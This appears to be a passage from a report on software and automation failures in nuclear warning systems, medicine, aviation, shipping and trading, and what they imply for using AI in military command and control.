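In a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter how officers had caught the error. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some of the sensor data directly, noticed the contradiction within a minute. The threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because its figure runs until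 NORAD's own formal assessment.

Some later accounts describe a larger reaction. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, writes that command centres notified the President, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown, however, told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and that officers had seen no need for the conference that would have included the President. Brown had a motive to reassure Carter, but he was writing secretly, within two weeks of the incident, and Carter would certainly have known whether anyone had called him.

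Brown also told Carter that such an incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning. Yet test data was taken for real data twice more within four months, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980, a new radar's software identified a simulated missile as real. The next day, an operator at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Military forces did not react either time. Staff had told every user about the second test 72 hours in advance, so the new procedures helped people recognise test data but did not keep it out of the system.

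The Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate test site. It also set up a unit to keep test data away from live systems. According to Smith, the unit has overseen about 150 test and exercise configurations a year without an incident.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

The next false alarms came from the equipment that passed NORAD's results to the other command posts. Brown gives this sequence of events for 3 June in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

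| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and soon 220 more that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

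NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed nothing wrong. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the error. This was an interoperability failure in which the other posts received false missile counts while NORAD's own data was correct.

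Hart and Goldwater report that officers at all the posts recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers differed between posts and followed no pattern that a real attack would produce. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because preparing it for take-off was a normal part of a threat assessment conference.

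NORAD installed a software change to catch the error. On 6 June, staff ran the system in its 3 June configuration to find the fault. The false attack reappeared despite the software change, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD had once more run a test on equipment connected to live command posts, because the separate test site did not begin work until late September.

After that, NORAD changed the format of its line-check messages and added a display of outgoing messages. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender attaches a number calculated from the message and the receiver repeats the calculation. If a circuit changes a 0 to a 2 on the way, the two results will almost certainly differ. SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

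Hart and Goldwater worried that slow purchasing rules left the warning system with obsolete computers. GAO found no connection between those rules and the false alarms, which it attributed to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. GAO's explanation fits the events better. A chip can also fail in a new computer. The faulty chip in this case would have done little harm if the messages used to test the line had not been formatted as attack warnings with the numbers set to zero.

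The best-known story from these alarms probably dates from 3 June 1980, although Robert Gates, later defense secretary, linked it to the exercise tape of 1979. Gates wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke at 3 a.m. to a call from his military assistant, William Odom, reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A further call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the President when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The 1980 date, which Kimball gives, fits the story because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and a chip that turns zeros into 2s would produce a figure of 2,200. Odom also said that he had listened to the Pentagon's conference call that night, according to the National Security Archive.

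### How much safety the checks provided

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, and the evidence supports them. But as the political scientist Scott Sagan has stressed, the checks worked partly because nothing else was happening. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine force launched four missiles for training, and one seemed to be heading for the United States, which led to a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed during that launch, the officers would have lost their best evidence of a false alarm, which was that the sensors had detected nothing.

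Such a coincidence was unlikely but not remote. Officers held 69 conferences about possible threats in the first half of 1980, which had about 8,700 half-hour periods. If the timing of false alarms and these conferences was unrelated, a half-hour false alarm had roughly a 0.8% chance of overlapping with a conference. The chance would presumably be higher in a crisis, when more forces would be moving.

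Brown also worried that officers might learn from repeated false alarms to disbelieve warnings and ignore a real one. This would be a different kind of omission error, because the alarm would have sounded. Hart and Goldwater doubted that officers busy tracing stray data could have dealt with an actual attack that followed.

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow when the system reported one US missile launch and then four more. Soviet radars could not check the report for several minutes, until any missiles would have risen above the horizon. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he reasoned that the United States would not begin a war with five missiles and he distrusted a warning system that had only recently entered service. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from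 high clouds for missile launches.

Petrov's reasoning was good but not conclusive, since an attacker might fire a few missiles at command posts before the main strike. He later described his decision as close to an even guess. If he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would still have had to believe the report and order a response.

The case shows that a person can stop a machine's error even with little time and no contrary sensor reading. It is much weaker evidence of how often people will. Neither country ever faced a real missile attack, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would also have had a perfect record. Five successes also rule out only very high failure rates. If Petrov's alarm and the four US threat assessment conferences had each had a 45% chance of ending in disaster, there would still have been about a 5% chance that all five ended safely (0.55<sup>5</sup>).

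### Rounding errors in new Minuteman guidance computers

Replacement software has also caused problems in the missiles. In the late 1990s the US Air Force began replacing the guidance computers of its Minuteman III missiles because the electronics were ageing and spare parts had run out. The programme covered 652 guidance units and cost about $1.9 billion, according to DOT&E's *Minuteman III Guidance and Propulsion Replacement Programs (GRP)*. In August 2001, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon* reported that missiles with the new guidance and propulsion systems had been less accurate than their predecessors in all five tests so far.

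According to a later edition of the DOT&E report, investigators found that the software truncated numbers in some navigation calculations where the designers had intended it to round them. They also found a second error that gave the warhead a small unwanted velocity at release.

Truncation matters because its errors all go in the same direction. If a program adds 10,000 positive numbers and rounds each one down to a whole unit, it loses half a unit each time on average, so the total is about 5,000 units too low. If it rounds to the nearest unit instead, positive and negative errors partly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 29 units. The Patriot clock at Dhahran went wrong in a similar way, through a tiny error that always had the same sign.

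On test flights from California to Kwajalein, the errors added together. On other routes they might have scattered the warheads without shifting their average point of impact much, and DOT&E considered it fortunate that the test route had exposed the problem. The first four flights with corrected software suggested that the fix had worked.

The flight tests revealed the errors, but only after the Air Force had begun installing the new systems in operational missiles in 2000. DOT&E still judged the upgraded missile better overall, because greater reliability made up for the lost accuracy. Borja and Ramana suggest that the designers' specifications were probably incomplete, since secrecy limits what programmers are told. That is possible, but DOT&E described intended rounding that the software did not perform, which an ordinary programming mistake would explain equally well.

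### Whether nuclear systems should stay simple

Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argues that false alarms never led to a loss mostly because engineers built nuclear systems conservatively. Her main example is the bomb itself, whose designers prevented accidental detonation through isolation (barriers between the detonator and stray electricity), incompatibility (a firing signal unlike anything that occurs by chance) and inoperability (parts that stop working in a crash or fire). They relied on simple mechanical devices and avoided software.

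Leveson values simplicity because complex systems can fail even when every part works. In one of her examples, a pilot on a planned test tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed, and because an antenna was in the dummy's way, it fired a live missile. Leveson would therefore keep software in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to a minimum. She would also exclude AI, because engineers have no way to show that it is trustworthy.

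The 1980 alarms support part of this argument. NORAD's line-check message violated the principle of incompatibility because it differed from an attack warning only in its digits, and NORAD corrected this by changing the format. But Leveson's account of past success fits bombs better than warning systems. By 1981 the 427M system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. People and independent sensors stopped its false alarms, and several of the remedies were more software. Leveson also grants that sufficiently rigorous developers can make software very reliable, as they did for the Space Shuttle.

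The strongest case for modernisation begins with the fact that age alone does not make equipment safe. Parts wear out, and fewer people know how to repair them. Davis of the Air Force's Global Strike Command told the Senate in 2026 that the Minuteman III missile had been on alert for 55 years. The Air Force planned for ten years and, according to GAO, is studying whether the missile could serve until 2050.

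Better computers could also prevent some false alarms. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. NORAD's computers were then too weak to use the most accurate tracking methods for most of the 4,000 objects it followed in space. Better tracking might have made the rocket body easier to recognise, though GAO does not make that connection.

Software could also give leaders more time to decide. If it cut the assessment of an alarm from six minutes to two, a leader with eight minutes' warning would have six minutes to decide instead of two. That would be a large gain if the faster answer were as reliable as the slower one. In 1979 officers used the six minutes to compare the display with the sensors, and if an aid saved time by skipping that comparison, the leader's extra minutes would be much less useful.

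Modernisation can also connect systems that used to be separate. Hayes (2015), in *Nuclear command-and-control in the Millennials era*, contrasts the older nuclear networks, which relied largely on teletype and telephone, with the shared networks of conventional forces. He argues that loose connections between American commands kept errors from spreading during the Cold War, while the centralised Soviet system spread them quickly. A common network could give officers more information in peacetime, but it could also lead to more shared faults when something breaks.

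Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, weighs the drawbacks and benefits of AI separately for each use. He sees possible benefits in predictive maintenance and operational planning, and risks that are partly inherent in machine learning. Judging each use separately seems more practical than a ban. A mechanic can inspect a pump that a program wrongly predicts will fail, but nobody can inspect the missile in a false report of an attack, and there is little time for other checks.

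### What a promise of human control leaves out

US policy is clearest about the launch decision. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions (AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*). In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes a growing international consensus on that point.

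Officials have been less specific about what AI may do before the decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making in NC3 but must never make the decisions. Peters (2026), writing from outside government, takes a similar position in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. He opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use large language models to understand how a conflict might escalate.

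A pledge that only a person can order a launch would still allow AI to filter satellite detections, combine them with radar data, estimate how likely an attack is and draft the summary that the President hears. The President has no independent way of knowing whether missiles are in the air, so an error in the summary could decide the outcome as surely as an error in the launch order.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, made a broader promise to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing" the President's decision as well as executing it. This is an improvement because it puts people earlier in the chain, but an officer who reads out an AI assessment would satisfy it even with no way to check the assessment's basis. After interviews and discussions, NTI (2025), a nuclear security nonprofit, raised a similar concern that a human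 in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient if technology undermines the information people rely on. Lin's *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists an adversary's use of AI to feed disinformation to decision-makers as a separate danger.

AI could do the most harm without anybody breaking the pledge if it is used to combine sensor readings. A program might learn that a satellite alert usually precedes a radar detection, and so treat a faint radar return as a missile whenever a satellite has reported one. The officer would then see two sensors agreeing, although the satellite alert had influenced how the program interpreted the radar. Nobody could measure how well such a program recognises a real nuclear attack because, as AI Frontiers points out, there are no data from a nuclear war to train it on.

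In June 1980 the duty officers' boards showed the sensors' own readings alongside the false missile counts, and according to Brown this made the officers suspect an error from the start. A modern display could replace both with a single AI estimate of the chance of attack. A policy to prevent this would have to require that officers keep a direct view of at least two kinds of sensor, whose data reach the screen through software they do not share.

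## Evidence from medicine, aviation, ship handling and trading

No army can test its warning software against a real nuclear attack, and most air-defence crews never face a real missile. Hospitals see thousands of cases and usually find out later who was ill, so researchers can measure what happens when clinicians receive right or wrong advice. In aviation, ship handling and trading, investigators have traced how one new function disrupted an older system. Some of this evidence is stronger than any from war, although not all of it applies to war.

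### Clinicians who received wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, these figures show how far the ratings moved with the advice, but not how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone.

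A larger study did include unaided judgements. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients and rated their concern about each. Sometimes they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or both.

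Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who ran the study, scored participants on how well their concern separated emergency patients from the others. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), they report that participants did 53% to 67% better than unaided when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% means participants were more concerned about non-emergency patients than emergency patients. Suppose unaided nurses rate their concern three points higher for emergency patients than for others. The most accurate predictions would widen that gap to between 4.6 and 5 points, and the most misleading would change it to between 0.1 and minus 0.6.

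The algorithm struggled with some cases that unaided nurses found easy, but participants who saw a misleading prediction got those cases wrong too. A person should be most likely to catch a machine's errors when the two find different cases hard, so an organisation that measured the nurses and the algorithm separately would have overestimated how well they would check each other.

Training in AI may not prevent such errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those with error-free suggestions. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial does not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

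Experience with the task seems to protect people better. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study from August 2026 in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its answers. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Experienced primary care physicians stayed about as accurate when the AI was wrong, but medical students deferred to it more.

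The physicians also deferred more to the AI if they saw its answer before forming their own. The West Point cadets always answered first, which may partly explain their low rate of automation bias.

### Explanations and citations

Results so far are mixed on whether an aid's explanations help people catch its errors, as many designers hope they will. In the nursing study, the AI's notes made little difference once participants had also seen its prediction. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

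Step-by-step reasoning looked more promising in a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked each radiologist to diagnose 20 patients. One group worked alone. The other three groups each received one form of help from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group. The gains from the single diagnosis and the list were 5.0 and 2.5 points, and could each be due to chance.

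Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures on wrong advice give this little support. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases if they saw step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% if they saw a single diagnosis. The reasoning may instead have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 80% of cases right instead of 75%, a difference of one case in 20. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, but disappeared in a comparison limited to cases where all three versions of the advice were right or all were wrong.

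When the advice was wrong, radiologists did worst with the ranked list. They gave its first diagnosis 80% of the time when both that diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. This is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one answer too soon. A list of threats ranked by urgency could have the same effect on an air-defence crew, although the radiologists in this experiment were not under time pressure.

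Citations are supposed to let a reader check an answer against its source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, an AI assistant that answers questions about skin disease and shows excerpts from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer and judged whether each excerpt supported it. They could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the cases in which either the physician or CORA was wrong at first, but not both.

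| | At least one excerpt seemed to support CORA | No excerpt seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

A wrong answer from CORA was about eight times as likely to mislead a physician when an excerpt seemed to support it. The excerpts resembled the bad shared data in the earlier probability model, because CORA had supplied both the answer and the evidence for checking it.

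However, the second row covers only 48 decisions. Also, the physicians judged the excerpts after seeing CORA's answer, and some may have found an excerpt supportive because the answer had already convinced them, in which case the excerpt did not cause the switch.

The same table shows that under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. Physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA had the right one, and gave up a right answer in 17 cases where CORA was wrong. Counting only the 17 cases would make a useful aid look harmful.

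A warning from separate software may help more than an explanation from the aid itself. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases using ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure. The light would also give false reassurance on any case that all three models got wrong.

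### What differed in the Swedish mammography trial

Unlike these experiments, a trial in ordinary breast screening found clear benefits from AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. With AI, the software decided whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two and helped them detect cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

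The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, but the difference could be due to chance. From these rates, AI-supported screening found about 340 cancers and missed 82, while standard screening found about 260 and missed 93. AI helped find roughly 75 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Finding many of the extra cancers at the next screening instead might have done no harm, so the rise in detection may overstate the benefit to patients.

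Even so, the radiologists did not do worse with AI, as the experiments suggested they might. One reason is that the Swedish trial averaged over every woman screened, whereas Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong and looked at those cases separately. Radiologists could have made some errors by following the AI and still have done better overall, as the students did in Skitka's flight simulation.

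The same caution applies to the randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where pathologists became less accurate after AI advice in 32 observations, or 0.6%. Only 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. These figures imply about 5,300 observations, most of them presumably with correct advice. The 12 harmful cases would be nearly a quarter of the AI's errors if it was wrong in 1% of observations, but only about 2% if it was wrong in 10%.

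Another difference is that the Swedish AI directed the radiologists' attention, and at least one of them still read every mammogram, whereas an identity label on a track can replace the operator's own search.

The trial also differed from air defence in what followed an alarm. AI-supported screening raised about 790 false alarms and 340 true ones, so only 30% of its alarms were true, not much better than the 20% in the earlier Patriot example. But a woman with a suspicious mammogram gets more tests before anyone operates, and a biopsy does not depend on the software that raised the alarm.

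Clinicians at work may also defer less than volunteers in an experiment. The trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help and found no reliable way to tell them apart. This is good evidence that the physicians were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but comparing whole sets of notes could easily miss an occasional wrong diagnosis.

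### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

For the 737 MAX, Boeing put larger engines on an airliner that dated from the 1960s. The engines sat further forward and changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS. It moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too large. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare them.

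The aircraft already used these sensors for the stall warning and to correct the airspeed and altitude displays. A false reading in those functions could confuse the crew, but the pilots still controlled the aircraft. The same false reading could cause MCAS to move the tail.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault within seconds as a runaway stabiliser, in which the tail keeps moving without a command. Crews had long trained for a runaway and knew to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. But MCAS moved the stabiliser, stopped and started again, and the faulty sensor set off other warnings at the same time.

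Fear of Landing's *NTSB Summary* describes a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 28 October 2018. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the captain's instruments showed a lower speed and altitude than the co-pilot's. When the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered this and later inputs until the captain turned off the stabiliser's motor with the cutout switches. The captain turned the motor back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, notes that the crew went through three checklists, two for disagreeing instruments and one for a runaway stabiliser.

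The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft and did not use the switches. All 189 people on board died. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so neither crew knew it existed. They could feel the nose drop and see their instruments disagree, but nothing in the cockpit showed that one sensor was causing both problems. Boeing had designed an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but a software error had disabled it on aircraft without an optional display.

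After the crash, Boeing told airlines to use the cutout switches. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew used them when MCAS activated, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. Pilots therefore needed information about the fault, but having it did not give them a reliable way to recover.

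The accidents are closer to an interoperability failure, because Boeing connected an old sensor to a new function without considering what a false reading could now cause. They did not involve automation bias, since both crews tried to counteract the software until the end.

### Steering control on the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker in the Singapore Strait when it turned into the tanker's path. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

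The destroyer McCain had touch screens for steering and thrust. Software settings determined which station controlled the rudder and each of the two propellers, and the crew could transfer each control between stations separately. With a physical wheel and levers, the sailor holding them normally has control and can feel whether the two levers are level.

Shortly before the collision, the captain decided that one sailor should steer while another controlled the speed. The crew meant to move only the thrust controls to the second sailor's station but moved the steering there too. The helmsman found that the wheel no longer had any effect and reported a loss of steering, although the ship could be steered from another station throughout. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the system was in a backup manual mode,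 which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers.

The second sailor then tried to slow the ship. Task & Purpose reports that the two throttles were not linked and that the sailor did not realise the starboard propeller was turning much faster than the port one. The extra starboard thrust pushed the bow to port, towards the tanker. A brief port rudder order from the emergency steering station in the stern added to the turn. Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* reports that Singapore's investigators found the collision happened within three minutes of the sudden turn.

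The NTSB named the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause, because it had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Strong evidence supports this finding. According to the findings that PassageMaker reproduces, the bridge's written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between stations. Several sailors on watch had also come from another warship with significantly different steering controls, and had not been trained to make up for the difference.

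But the NTSB also found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. A system that needs more training to use safely is a worse choice for a navy that moves sailors between ships with different controls. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis called the control system "overly complex" and said complaints about the digital throttles were the most common feedback from the fleet, according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*.

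The Navy planned to start replacing the touch screens with mechanical controls in summer 2020, according to Professional Mariner. Physical throttles would make a mismatch between the propellers easier to feel, but they would not by themselves stop a crew from transferring steering to the wrong station.

The Patriot battalion's standby order in 2003 failed in a similar way, because ordering the launchers to ready also fired them. In both cases, people gave a command that did more than they intended because of the mode the system was already in.

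### Old code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, handled about a tenth of the trading in listed American shares. In the summer of 2012 it added code to its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code would let customers take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how the change cost the firm more than $460 million in one morning.

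The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the part that counted how many shares each customer had already received. Nobody tested Power Peg again, so nobody noticed that it would no longer stop when an order was filled.

A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The flag sent an order to the new programme on those seven but activated Power Peg on the eighth, so the same flag had two meanings within a single firm's software.

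When the market opened, the eighth server kept trading on customer orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 per order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but it did not pass that information to the router.

Staff could have noticed the problem before it cost anything. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. After the opening, senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind as trading grew heavier. The account also mixed positions from several sources,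 so staff could not quickly tell where the growing positions came from.

They tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made it worse. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg began running on those servers too. The fix failed because the update had also changed what the incoming orders contained. It was still reasonable to check the new code first, and removing new code is often the right response to a fault that appears after an update.

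The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, but the sequence of events is detailed enough to support that conclusion. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The error resembled NORAD's in 1979, when test data reached live displays. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

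### Lost orders in a new health-record system

In October 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs began replacing its health-record system, starting with a hospital in Spokane, Washington. Doctors there usually assumed that an order for a scan or a specialist appointment would reach someone who could act on it. When the new system could not match an order to a destination, it put the order in a file called the "unknown queue" and did not alert the doctor.

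The department's inspector general reported in July 2022 that more than 11,000 orders had ended up in the queue and that a clinical review had identified 149 cases of patient harm, about one for every 74 lost orders. The old system may have lost orders too, so the figure does not show how much worse the new one was overall, but the harm came from a specific fault in the exchange of data. A doctor looking at the record had no reason to suspect the fault, because an undelivered order looked like one that had been received but not yet carried out.

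### What carries over to military command

The clearest finding across fields is that people tend to follow an aid's answer, whether it is right or wrong. This was true of students in a flight simulation, nurses and radiologists, but much less so of experienced physicians who formed their own view first. The effect probably exists in military command as well, although the Israeli experiments found no evidence of automation bias among soldiers. Its size there is harder to infer from these studies, because it varied so much with experience, the format of the advice and the order in which people saw it.

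The evidence on explanations is harder to apply to command and control. Step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists, but notes on the data barely helped nurses who also saw a prediction, and citations could make physicians easier to mislead. A military buyer therefore has no good reason to assume that an aid is safer because it provides explanations. The effect of a second person also varies. Having two radiologists read the same mammogram is standard practice in screening, but working in pairs did not help the students in Skitka's experiments.

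The integration failures closely resemble the military ones, probably because such failures depend more on software and organisation than on the task. Boeing's sensor, Knight's flag and NORAD's line-check message were harmless until someone connected them to something new or a part failed. Operators usually saw the effects of the fault but not its source. Their responses made the problem worse at Knight and on the McCain, and NORAD's staff set off a second false alarm in 1980 while looking for the cause of the first.

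Over-reliance on advice played little part in these four cases. The pilots resisted MCAS, the McCain's helmsman thought working equipment had failed, and Knight's router did not need human approval. These cases therefore cannot confirm the earlier calculation that over-reliance and bad data multiply each other's effects. The experiment with CORA's citations comes closest to doing so, but it was small and its design could not establish cause.

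War also makes the risks harder to measure. The Swedish trial included about 775 cancers, and doctors learned within two years which ones screening had missed. Patriot's nine missile engagements in 2003 are too few to measure a miss rate as precisely, since a program that missed 28% of missiles would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all nine (0.72<sup>9</sup>). Crews learn even less when they decline to engage, because they may never find out what the object was.

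An enemy can also study an aid and exploit its errors. It can give a missile the flight profile of an airliner, or send decoys until a crew stops believing the aid's alarms. A military aid's error rate could therefore change as soon as the enemy learns which signals the aid uses, whereas an error rate from a medical trial should hold for similar patients next year, because tumours do not adapt to radiologists' software.

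## Why these accidents happen and what reduces the risk

The crews in the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024 were under threat, but the wrong labels, lost messages and confusing modes came from their own side. Enemy deception played no known part. Researchers disagree about why armed forces keep fielding systems that fail in this way, and the answer affects whether money should go to simpler systems, better crews or a different way of developing software.

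### Three explanations

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accidents theory, and Scott Sagan applied it to nuclear command. According to the theory, tight coupling requires someone at the centre with the authority to respond at once, while complexity requires that people close enough to a fault to understand it are free to act. An organisation cannot fully meet both needs, so Perrow considered some accidents unavoidable.

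Other researchers studied American aircraft carriers and submarines, which had run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. They called these high reliability organisations and credited their habits of deferring to whoever knows most about a problem, learning from failures, and moving authority between the centre and the front line as the situation changes.

*Machine Failing* argues that both theories start too late because they consider software only once it is in service. Jeffrey Ding blames development processes that gather operators' feedback only near the end. He expects these processes to produce confusing interfaces, hidden faults that early users would have found, and known faults that have become too expensive to fix. He cites research on military aviation mishaps that found 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage.

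| Explanation | Decisions that matter most | Evidence that would support it | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | How complex and tightly coupled to make the system | Small faults combined in a way nobody foresaw | Fewer connections and more time between steps |
| High reliability organisations | How units train, report faults and share authority | Units with the same equipment but better habits have fewer accidents | Experienced crews who may depart from procedure |
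| Late operator feedback | What buyers and designers settle years before service | A known or easily found fault survived because changing the design cost too much | Early trials with users, then constant revision |

Most accidents partly fit all three explanations. Ding therefore looks for a known fault that came from development, did not make the system more complex, and could not have been solved by more training. Such a fault would support his explanation and count against the other two.

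### How well Ding's cases support him

The Vincennes case comes close to meeting that standard. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He recalled screaming at his boss about it. The Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting that lasted a few hours. The display still didn't show the rate of change in 1988, when the Vincennes crew reported that a climbing airliner was descending.

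But Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, so RCA did hear from an experienced operator early. It overruled him. His story is better evidence that operators had too little influence than that they spoke too late.

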